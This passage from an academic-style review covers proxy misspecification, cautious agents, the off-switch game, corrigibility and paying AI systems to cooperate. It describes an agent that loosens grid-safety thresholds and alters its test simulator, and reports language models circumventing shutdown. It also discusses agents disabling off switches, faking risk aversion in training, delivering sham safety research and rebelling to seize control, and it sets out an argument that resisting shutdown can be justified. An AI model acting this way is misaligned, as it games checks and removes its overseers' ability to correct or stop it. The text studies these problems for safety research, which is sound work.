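Here v is the safety threshold, and u is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated function, plus half its standard deviation. For each outcome, we average over environments the chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these averages.

Marklund and colleagues also work through a toy case in which every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0), and u is the share of outcomes that are safe. Suppose half of all policies lead to safe outcomes, but only one outcome in a thousand is safe. An agent that acts at random scores 0.5, while one that maximizes an unrelated reward scores 0.001. For a threshold of 0.4, the expression in square brackets is about 3 bits. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, and the designer can't know which, the proxy needs at least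 3 million bits, because it has to rank a safe outcome highly whichever outcomes are available.

The problem is much worse in a realistic case. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which reduces outages, and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can patch this fault but can't list every such fault in advance. Describing a single outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

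The theorem assumes, however, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about another. It also assumes that what the designer wants is unrelated to what is attainable. Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by grouping outcomes into categories with equal reward. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. But the bound becomes weak if any category is broad enough to be reachable in almost every environment. With a = 0.9, the toy case needs about 3.4 bits instead of 3 million. Much therefore depends on whether people can describe what they want in broad categories that an optimizer can't exploit.

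The theorem also does not rely on lopsided payoffs. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the catastrophe can be the loss of most of what we already have. So the theorem supports the asymmetric-stakes argument mainly by giving a reason to think the probability of disaster is higher than it looks.

### Caution or weaker optimization?

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can do better than random behaviour, however little information the proxy contains. The agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

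pressure · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

where P₀ spreads its probability evenly over the best uninformed policies. For some proxy and some positive amount of pressure, the result beats P₀, provided that some of these policies occasionally turn out better than others.

Suppose half the policies are worth 0.6 and nearly all the rest are worth 0.4. The proxy scores these correctly, but it assigns a 1 to one policy in a million, which is really worth 0.

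| Pressure | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 0.03 |

Moderate optimisation pressure favours good policies over mediocre ones, but strong pressure favours policies that exploit the flaw in the proxy. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable level of pressure exists for some proxy. It doesn't provide a way to find that level or to predict how large the gain will be.

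This supports limiting optimization more than it supports objective-risk aversion. Suppose an agent scores each outcome by its lowest reward under any candidate objective and maximizes that score. The score is itself a fixed reward function and contains no more information about the true reward than the candidates did, so the theorem applies to this cautious agent too.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows when each remedy works. An agent controls two railway switches, which together have four settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. The agent's value function agrees on the first three but assigns 1 to the collision. Maximizing that function causes the collision, while choosing a setting at random yields an average of 0.5 by people's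 values.

If the agent also had the correct value function on its list, caution would help. An expected-value maximizer would still choose the collision if it gave the faulty function more than a 90% probability, but a worst-case agent would choose the best setting whatever probability it gave that function. If the correct function is not on the list, the worst-case agent also crashes the trains.

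Cross and colleagues prove that, in worlds that vary continuously, a proxy can match human values arbitrarily closely on average and still be catastrophic. Their proof constructs such a proxy by adding a very thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state. They acknowledge that such proxies are unnatural and that the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one. They suggest limiting optimization, for instance with a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of actions. If one action in a million is disastrous and the agent picks from the top 1%, the chance of disaster is at most one in 10,000, even if the proxy ranks every disastrous action at the top.

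The two remedies can overlap, as they do in the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues, which stays close to a base model.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that plans for the worst case among plausible world-models and asks for help. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get. The agent ranks the models from most to least probable and keeps adding them to a set, in that order, until their total probability exceeds a risk parameter β (different from the β that measures how reliably people choose). It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models in the set.

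If we treat the candidates in the running example as world-models, with their original payoffs, the agent behaves as follows:

| β | Models it considers | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | A | Bold |
| From 0.80 to just under 0.99 | A and B | Modest |
| 0.99 or more | A, B and C | Wait |

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying new things, so the agent can let a mentor, such as a human, act instead. At each step, it samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

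Cohen and Hutter prove a safety theorem about events that have never happened. Let E be such an event, and imagine a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model relative to the true one before E happens. As long as it remains among the models the agent considers, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or lets the mentor act. If w is the model's prior probability, then

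P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

The designer doesn't have to describe E or even think of it. But the true world must be among the agent's models, and detecting E must be simple enough for the agent's models to include it. The mentor may still cause E.

The β needed can be very close to 1. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999999. Starting with a long period in which the mentor makes every decision would raise the probability of the true model. But this can't change the ratio between the probabilities of the true model and its doomed copy, so an event that is complicated to describe will still need a very high β.

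The proof also applies equally to good and bad events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will also avoid an equally simple unprecedented success, unless the mentor brings it about.

A more encouraging performance theorem shows that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. This holds if the agent's models include both the true world and the mentor's policy, and the rewards it actually receives stay above some positive minimum. The agent can also outperform its mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to take the better action more than half the time.

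Cohen and Hutter expect larger gains in practice, since humans often miss patterns that are 99% likely to be real. But this argument applies to an agent with β = 0.99, and the safety guarantee above needs a far more pessimistic one. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor, and for a rich set of models nobody can compute the agent's choices.

Another limitation of the theorem is that guarantees of this type evaluate an agent only from the state it has reached, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. An agent already in an inescapable trap counts as successful because it can do no better from there. The paper instead compares its agent with a mentor who starts from the same place. This agent needs no probabilities over models. It asks for help in unfamiliar situations and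 assumes that the mentor's action in one situation works nearly as well in similar ones. Its average shortfall relative to the mentor and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

The guarantee improves slowly when situations have many features. With ten features, the bound on the average shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the 22nd root of time, so halving it takes about four million times as long. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that, without further assumptions, an agent that doesn't constantly ask for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

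### The value of waiting

Some disasters are worse because nobody can reverse them. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies this problem for wild land that a developer might build on. If we preserve the land now, we can still develop it later, when we know more.

Suppose the agent in the running example must choose between Bold and Wait, and can't undo Bold. If it waits, it will learn the true objective and can then choose again. Acting now earns a bonus g. With the original payoffs:

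Bold now: g + 6.8

Wait, then choose Bold only if A is true: 0.8 × 10 = 8

The agent should act now only if g is greater than 1.2. If Bold pays −1,000 under C and C has a probability of 0.1%, g must be greater than 2.2. This looks like caution, but the agent is maximizing expected value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, writes the value of a first choice as

reward now + E[ max over later choices of reward later ]

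Someone who ignores learning picks the single later choice with the best average payoff. They would value waiting at 6.8 and act now for any positive g. Accounting for learning adds 1.2 to the value of waiting. This is the quasi-option value, the value of being able to use new information after waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that a correct analysis already includes the value of waiting, so it shouldn't be added as a separate benefit. They also repeat Arrow and Fisher's point that an irreversible action may still be the right one. But they warn that analysts often replace uncertain quantities with their averages, which hides this value. An agent that plans with only the posterior mean makes the same mistake, so it sees no reason to wait.

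A penalty on spread is a poor remedy for this because it is the same whether or not information is coming, so it can deter the agent from acting even when it would learn nothing by waiting. Planning with the full posterior solves the problem directly.

Sometimes an agent can get information only by acting. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field contains enough oil. Fisher and Hanemann agree that this strengthens the case for some development, though how much depends on how small a trial can be and still provide the information. An agent that can ask people what they want has good reason to wait for the answer. But if people can judge a result only once they see it, a small, reversible trial may be better than waiting.

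### When waiting is the disaster

Wait scores zero in the running example only by convention. Marklund and colleagues similarly assume that an idle agent leaves the present value of the world intact. This assumption is reasonable for a coding agent that has not yet changed anything, but an agent that already runs a power grid could cause a blackout by stopping.

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strongest form of precaution because it forbids inaction as well as action. If Bold and Wait are the only options, and Bold loses 1,000 under C while Wait loses 1,000 under B, a worst-case agent can't choose between them. An expected-value maximizer chooses Bold, because its mean is −3.1 and Wait's is −190. When both options could lead to disaster, the agent needs the probabilities that a worst-case rule ignores.

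The same dispute arises over whether to build superintelligent AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some major medical advance. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes him as saying that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". On the simplest version of this reasoning, someone with 40 years left who could expect 1,400 after a successful transition to superintelligence should accept up to a 97% chance of death. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept.

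Bostrom's calculation considers only people who already exist. The post presenting *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that it leaves out the aim of minimizing existential risk from an impersonal perspective. If future generations count, extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths during a delay, and this asymmetry may again favour waiting.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to make AI safe but leaves them exposed for longer to other dangers, such as synthetic biology, that a superintelligence might reduce. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk. The delay then reduces the total risk of extinction only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that.

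## Whether caution makes an agent accept correction

If an agent turns out to have the wrong objective, people may still be able to stop it, provided that it lets them. An agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to be corrigible in this way, even if it is not risk-averse, because it might be wrong and someone else could check. A cautious agent has the same reason, so it seems natural to expect corrigibility from it too.

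### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a simple game. An agent is considering an action worth U to a person. The person knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent has three choices. It can bypass the person and act, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

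A rational person allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative. The three choices are therefore worth

Acting: E[U]

Switching itself off: 0

Deferring: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U is, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so deferring is never worse. It is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative.

In the running example, the agent maximizes expected value, and Bold is worth 10 with probability 0.80 and −6 with probability 0.20. Acting is worth 6.8 and deferring is worth 0.80 × 10 = 8. The difference of 1.2 is the expected loss the person would prevent. It equals the value of waiting for information in the previous section, because here the person's decision is the information.

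The argument works only if the person's decision depends on U. If the switch were triggered at random and left the agent on with probability p, deferring would be worth p × E[U], which is never more than the value of the better option between acting and switching off. The agent also has little reason to defer when it is almost sure of U's value. Suppose its belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. Deferring to a rational person is worth 0.40 more than acting if the standard deviation is 2, but only 0.004 more if it is 0.5.

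Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how much an agent trusted a noisy hint about U and found that it was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made the agent more willing to defer but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

### What risk aversion adds

When asking has no drawbacks and the person is rational, deferring is at least as good as acting under every candidate objective. Deferring therefore ranks at least as high as acting under expected value, CVaR and the worst-case rule, so risk aversion can make a difference only if asking has drawbacks or the person makes mistakes.

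Suppose that asking costs c, perhaps because it takes up someone's time. A risk-neutral agent asks about Bold if c is below 1.2. Deferring also reduces the spread, because it pays 10 under A and 0 under B and C, which gives a standard deviation of 4 instead of 6.4. Leaving Modest and Wait aside, an agent that uses the lower confidence bound asks if

8 − c − 4k > 6.8 − 6.4k

or, rearranged,

c < 1.2 + 2.4k

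With k = 0.5, the agent is willing to pay up to 2.4, twice as much as a risk-neutral agent.

However, more caution can also make an agent less willing to ask. Once k is above about 1.06, Bold scores below zero, so the agent would rather switch itself off than act without asking. The largest loss it will accept in order to ask is then 8 − 4k, which falls to zero at k = 2. An agent with a higher k switches itself off even when it loses nothing by asking. It rejects an option that can't turn out worse than the one it picks, which is the flaw in spread penalties described in the first section. An agent that uses CVaR with α = 20% scores both deferring and switching off at 0, so even a tiny loss from asking makes it switch itself off. These two agents aren't dangerous, but they would get little done.

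### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car whose only passenger is a small child. Nobody would want the car to offer the child an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and would learn almost nothing from the child's decision.

Their analysis of imperfect people assumes that the agent's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and π′(U) its slope. For a bell curve,

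E[π(U) · U] = μ · E[π(U)] + σ² · E[π′(U)]

If μ is positive, the agent's alternative to deferring is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting this gives

gain from deferring = σ² · E[π′(U)] − μ · P(the person presses the switch)

The last term is what the agent would lose if the presses were random. The term with σ² is what it gains because people press less often when the action is better. The agent defers when the gain outweighs the loss, which happens when the agent is unsure enough and the person is discerning enough.

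Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell-curve assumption. In their version the agent can have any belief about U, and the person makes the right choice with some probability, which may differ between good and bad actions. Deferring is then worth

P(U ≥ 0) · P(right if U ≥ 0) · E[U if U ≥ 0] + P(U < 0) · P(wrong if U < 0) · E[U if U < 0]

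If the person is right about Bold with probability p in either case, the expected value of deferring is 8p − 1.2(1 − p). This exceeds 6.8 only if p is above 87%, so a risk-neutral agent stops deferring to someone who is wrong more than about one time in eight.

A cautious agent can accept correction from a less reliable person. If we average over the person's random slips under each objective and then apply the lower confidence bound, the agent defers when p is above (8 − 4k)/(9.2 − 1.6k). This threshold falls from 71% at k = 0.5 to 53% at k = 1. Bold is the risky option here, so the agent values even an unreliable check on it.

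Caution has the opposite effect when shutdown is the riskier option. Suppose an agent runs a power grid and must decide whether to leave its off switch working. The payoffs below are losses compared with the best possible outcome. In the last of the three cases, people don't realize how much they depend on the agent, and half the time they switch it off and cause a blackout, which is a loss of 100.

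| What is true | Probability | Switch disabled | Switch working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent should carry on, and people know it | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent should stop | 0.30 | −10 | 0 |
| The agent should carry on, but people don't know it | 0.05 | 0 | −50 |
| Mean | | −3 | −2.5 |
| Standard deviation | | 4.6 | 10.9 |

A risk-neutral agent leaves the switch working. An agent that uses the lower confidence bound disables it if k is above 0.08, and so does an agent that uses CVaR with α = 20% or minimizes its largest regret. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the value of shutdown to zero "without loss of generality". This doesn't change what an expected-value maximizer chooses, but a cautious agent's choice can depend on how bad shutdown might be under each candidate objective. A designer who adds caution to make an agent easier to stop therefore has to check which option the agent considers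 safe.

### Agents that learn from people's choices

In the original game, the agent starts with a belief about U whose source is unspecified. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the agent learns this belief from the person, who first sends it a list of comparisons between options. The agent fits a statistical model to the comparisons to get a mean and a spread for the value of each option. It then acts, does nothing or defers. The person's comparisons and final decision both contain random errors.

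If the person is rational, deferring is always at least as good as the alternatives. If the person makes errors, an uncertain agent may or may not defer, but an agent with no uncertainty never does. If communication carries a penalty, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a rational person.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons in each. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the person's values never deferred. They also tried three agents that kept approximate posteriors, and the choice of approximation made little difference. An agent with only a point estimate can't be cautious either, because it has no spread to penalize. Most reward models for language models output a single score, so neither deference nor caution could work with them unless developers add some measure of uncertainty.

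The simulations confirm a theorem about agents that maximize expected value, but they don't show how a trained network will treat its off switch. Benavoli and colleagues also count every failure to defer as disabling the switch, although a chatbot that answers without asking a question hasn't disabled anything. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned real language models that starting their next task would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence over what users write. The off-switch game doesn't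 predict this. We can use the game to work out which incentives follow from a set of assumptions, but we need experiments to learn whether a trained system behaves like the agent in the game.

The follow-up also examines how developers usually collect data, which is to make people choose between two answers even when they can't compare them. Suppose someone cares about both speed and safety but has no fixed way of trading one against the other. When forced to choose, they may weigh the two slightly differently each time and so answer inconsistently. The inconsistency is greatest when one option is faster and the other safer, and it disappears when one option is better on both. An agent that assumes a single scale of value will mistake this inconsistency for error, and if it has no uncertainty it will never defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting people say they can't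 compare two options solves this problem. Deferring to a rational person with several values is then never clearly worse than the alternatives. But the agent may also be unable to rank its own options, and the theory gives no rule for what it should do then.

### When the agent has learned all it can

The incentive to defer depends on the person knowing something the agent doesn't, so the incentive shrinks as the agent learns. AI alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

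Suppose that the agent becomes more and more confident in A. If q is its probability for A, the most it will pay to ask about Bold is 6(1 − q) under expected value, and 6(1 − q) + 6k√(q(1 − q)) under the lower confidence bound:

| Probability of A | Expected value | Lower confidence bound, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| 0.999999 | 0.000006 | 0.006 |

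Risk aversion slows the decline considerably but doesn't stop it. Human error also matters more as the agent learns. At q = 0.999, a risk-neutral agent won't defer, even when deferring carries no penalty, unless the person is right more than 99.94% of the time.

The agent may disable its switch even before it has learned the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there are other sources, the agent might disable its switch, find out what people want and then decide. In the running example, an agent that learned the true objective this way would average 8.38, the figure from the first section. If it lets the person decide about Bold now, it averages 8, because a shutdown under B would take away its chance to choose Modest. Risk aversion makes this worse because learning first also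 has the smaller spread, so its advantage under the lower confidence bound grows from 0.38 to about 0.38 + 0.75k.

Uncertainty that an agent can never resolve gives it no reason to accept correction. If people act on knowledge of the true objective, the agent can learn about that objective by watching them. If their behaviour reveals nothing, the agent has no reason to defer to them. A risk-neutral agent averages over the uncertainty it can't resolve, then behaves as if it had a fixed objective.

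Defenders of uncertain agents reply that resisting shutdown isn't always a mistake. If the agent's candidate objectives included the true one and it learned correctly, it would be right that shutting it down would make things worse for people. Such an agent would be aligned with what people want but no longer corrigible. On this view, the problem is misspecification. The standard example of fully updated deference gives the true objective a probability of zero from the start, and an agent with that flaw will go wrong whether or not it accepts shutdown. There may also be a practical problem, since developers under competitive pressure tend to select AI systems for capability rather than well-calibrated beliefs.

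The trouble with this reply is that many people want corrigibility because they expect misspecification. They want an agent that people can stop even if its method of learning values leads to the wrong answer, and uncertainty about the objective doesn't provide that. Such uncertainty could still be useful for a limited period. The agent may have more to learn for a long time, and models of human error might improve quickly enough as AI advances that acting on the current best guess is acceptable. Both sides can agree that uncertainty about the objective produces deference only while the agent expects to learn something from people.

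Risk aversion can still affect an agent's choices after it has finished learning, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent defer to people. If the evidence can't distinguish A from B and C, an agent that scores actions by a lower confidence bound keeps preferring Modest to Bold, while a risk-neutral agent goes back to Bold. But if people's decisions carry no further information, waiting for permission multiplies Bold's score by the probability that they allow it. Waiting therefore can't score higher than both acting and switching off, so the cautious agent has no reason to obey.

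An agent does better if it never relies entirely on its posterior. Suppose it gives weight ε to the worst payoff under any candidate on its list. Even if it is certain of A, it will give up as much as 6ε in payoff to ask a rational person about Bold, because the person would prevent a loss of 6 under B or C. With ε = 5% this is 0.3, and learning never reduces it, so the agent will keep asking questions long after it needs to. The rule works only if the agent believes people would stop it if B or C were true, and if the true objective is on its list.

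### Making obedience part of the objective

Another approach, which Benavoli and colleagues consider, is to add a bonus to the agent's utility for accepting shutdown, so that its compliance doesn't depend on doubt about its objective. The bonus has to depend on the person's instruction, because an agent that always prefers to stay on will try to block the switch, and one that always prefers to be off will try to trigger it. If developers train the agent on examples that leave out the instruction, it will learn whichever preference is more common in the data.

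Task value can also outweigh any finite bonus for compliance. If compliance is worth 100 and each task is worth 3, an agent that could finish 34 more tasks by ignoring the switch would ignore it. An infinite bonus prevents this, but then every option that earns the bonus has infinite value and the agent can't tell good work from bad. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a lexicographic ordering, in which the agent compares options by compliance and uses task value only to break ties. They call such preferences non-Archimedean because no amount of task value adds up to one act of compliance.

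These preferences violate the continuity axiom, as the worst-case rule does, and have a similar drawback. If the agent isn't certain that an action will leave the switch working, it will give up any amount of task value for a slightly better chance of keeping it working. Benavoli and colleagues see this danger in a rule such as "do not kill", which could stop a robot from driving anywhere because every trip carries some risk of an accident. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot.

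*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops this approach further and doesn't require the agent to be uncertain about preferences. The agent has five separate utility functions, which reward, in order of priority, deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The deference function gives the agent +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission or switching itself off. Because the task reward has an upper limit, finite weights can put deference first if the gaps between the weights are large enough.

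Nayebi proves that this agent always waits for the person in a one-step off-switch game, even if the person often makes mistakes and the two have different information. As Nayebi notes, Garber and colleagues had found that telling the person more can make an ordinary agent less willing to wait in games where the two have different information. A further theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. It shows that the probability of a safety failure stays small if developers learn each of the five functions with only a small error.

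Nayebi proves that an agent that always obeys isn't necessarily beneficial, and that a beneficial agent doesn't necessarily always obey. The proof of benefit assumes that people press the off switch whenever they should expect the agent's action to do harm. The approach avoids the problem of fully updated deference because learning more about the task doesn't change the agent's reward for waiting. But developers still have to train a network to recognize deference and truthfulness, and if the network gets these wrong, the agent's objective is again misspecified.

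### Risk aversion in resources

The argument so far assumes that the agent is trying to do what people want. An agent with some other goal has no reason to treat people's decisions as evidence about that goal. Objective-risk aversion also doesn't restrain an agent that is certain of a bad objective, because the agent gives no weight to any other objective. In the Forethought paper, Thornley and MacAskill recommend risk aversion in resources for this case instead.

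Their idea is to pay AI systems for cooperating. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of seizing control of the universe if it rebels and gets nothing if it fails. It thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay what they promise. If it is risk-neutral in resources, it will cooperate only for more than 98% of everything it could seize. Now suppose instead that its utility for w dollars is 1 − exp(−0.01w), the same curve as in the first section with a constant added. This utility can never exceed 1, so even the whole universe is worth only 1. If s is the chance that rebellion succeeds and t the chance that people pay, the AI cooperates for x dollars when

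t · (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > s

which gives these minimum payments, rounded up to the next dollar:

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 60% | $180 |
| 50% | 99% | $71 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99% | 95% | No payment is enough |

If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, a total of $394 is equivalent to a wage of about ten cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying much more in case the AI is less risk-averse or less trusting than it seems. An AI can also be too risk-averse, so that it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394.

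Objective-risk aversion is supposed to help an agent that wants what people want but isn't sure what that is. Risk aversion in resources is a safeguard for the case where training has failed and the agent wants something else, so its justification doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty about its objective. An agent can have either attitude without the other. Thornley and MacAskill note that a risk-averse AI needn't be cautious with other people's money, just as hedge funds design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own savings will take risks with the fund's money.

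The scheme's most obvious limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that no payment will satisfy an AI that is surer of winning than of being paid. Critics also object that the scheme may only delay a rebellion until one is more likely to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that the scheme won't restrain extremely powerful systems. But they argue that weaker systems will come first, and that people could pay those systems to reveal their goals and do safety research, which would help align the stronger ones.

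Critics also doubt that payment can buy good work when nobody can judge its quality, as is often the case in safety research. A misaligned AI could hand over research that only looks sound and still be paid. Proposed remedies include audits, criticism from other AIs, and delaying payment until people can evaluate the work. Waiting five years would raise the $394 to about $633. Delayed payment works only if the AI believes that people will still be around and willing to pay, and that they will eventually be able to tell good research from bad.

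If small payments can win an AI's cooperation, outsiders might bribe it too. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a risk-averse AI cares much more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks its developer is 51% likely to pay $394, it will turn down a 50% chance of the whole universe from anyone else. Developers can build a record of keeping their promises, and an AI can never be sure that a stranger's offer isn't a test. This protection disappears if the developer has a worse reputation than the outsider.

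The AI might also fake risk aversion during training so it can rebel later. Thornley and MacAskill think this is less likely than faked obedience, because risk aversion is a simple trait that training could instil before the AI can scheme. They concede that this trait might not carry over from small gambles to an attempt to take over the world, and developers can't safely test that directly.

Risk aversion in resources can make an AI less obedient. If an AI's only goal is human welfare, and each unit of resources adds the same amount of welfare, then training it to be risk-averse in resources would also make it risk-averse about welfare. It might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because of a tiny risk of a terrible future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out worse fates. Thornley and MacAskill reply that payments would often keep such an AI obedient,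 since it could spend them on making a catastrophe less bad. But they concede that this fails when following an instruction would multiply a very small risk by a thousand or more, and they advise companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

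## Experiments in simulated worlds

Researchers have tested cautious agents in simulated worlds that contain a hidden hazard. If such an agent avoids the hazard, it may do so because of its posterior rather than its caution. To tell which, experiments should compare it with a risk-neutral agent that has the same posterior, and report the task reward each agent earns.

### A stated reward as evidence

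This line of work began with *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Alice writes a reward function and tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes the function literally has no reason to avoid the lava.

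Their remedy is to treat Alice's function as evidence about which behaviour is good on the training map. A reward function here is a list of weights, one for each feature of the terrain. If w is what Alice really wants, the chance that Alice writes the function w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w · φ̃)

where φ̃ counts how much of each feature the robot meets, on average, when it follows w̃ on the training map. A high β means that Alice is good at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives

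P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) sums exp(β · w · φ) over every function Alice could have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whichever function Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's posterior for the lava weight is the same as its prior. The robot has learned about grass and targets, and it is rightly still uncertain about lava.

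Computing Z(w) exactly is impractical, because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every possible function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions, and the other treats Alice's function as if it were β demonstrations of good behaviour on the training map. Either way, the robot then draws a set of candidate functions from the posterior and plans for the worst of them.

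### Lavaland

They tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are 5% lava. There were four conditions:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Why lava is a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Alice chose the function without lava in mind |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other |
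| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell | Alice's function, fitted to examples of the other terrains, gives lava an arbitrary value |
| Classifier | The output of a classifier trained on the other terrains | The classifier has no category for lava |

The measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The cautious robot touched it much less often than the literal one in the first two conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Both robots had more trouble with the classifier, because each test map had several lava cells and there was a good chance that the classifier would mistake at least one for a target.

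This comparison doesn't isolate risk aversion, because the literal robot had neither the risk aversion nor the posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't test a robot that maximized expected reward under the same posterior, whose performance would have depended on the prior. In the last two conditions, dirt is worth 0.1 and grass −0.2. If the prior for lava is symmetric around zero, a risk-neutral robot treats lava as worth 0 and will cross it to avoid grass. If the prior reflects a belief that unfamiliar terrain is usually bad, the risk-neutral robot avoids lava too.

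The measure also ignores the task. A robot that never moved would have a perfect score.

### Caution needs a reference point

As the first section showed, adding a constant to every payoff under one candidate objective can change a worst-case agent's choice, but not an expected-value maximizer's. The zero point of a learned reward function is usually arbitrary, but it can affect whether a robot that plans for the worst case takes a risk.

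In the appendix to their paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points against which to measure each candidate's rewards:

- the robot's starting position, which then scores zero under every candidate
- the robot's typical behaviour on the training map
- the logarithm of the sum of exp(reward) over all available paths, which corrects for how much reward a candidate offers in total

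Each of these moves along with any constant added to a candidate, so the constant cancels. They can still lead to different choices. Suppose a robot with two candidate objectives can cross an unfamiliar patch to reach a target or stay where it is. Crossing is worth 10 under the first candidate and −1 under the second, and staying is worth 0 under both. If typical training behaviour is worth 8 under the first and 2 under the second, a worst-case robot chooses as follows:

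| Reference point | Crossing (first, second candidate) | Staying (first, second candidate) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 10, −1 | 0, 0 | Stay |
| Training behaviour | 2, −3 | −8, −2 | Cross |
| All available paths | 0.0, −1.3 | −10.0, −0.3 | Cross |

If the reference is the starting position, only harm counts as a loss. With the other two references, missing a reward also counts as a loss. Using the third reference is close to minimax regret, because the logarithm is roughly the reward of the best available path.

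Using training behaviour as the reference point worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a path like those it had taken in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. For example, the starting position would be a poor choice for a car stalled on a railway crossing.

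They made this comparison on the first two conditions and used it to choose the planner for the main experiment, so the main results for those conditions may make the method look slightly better than it is.

### Each step or the whole path

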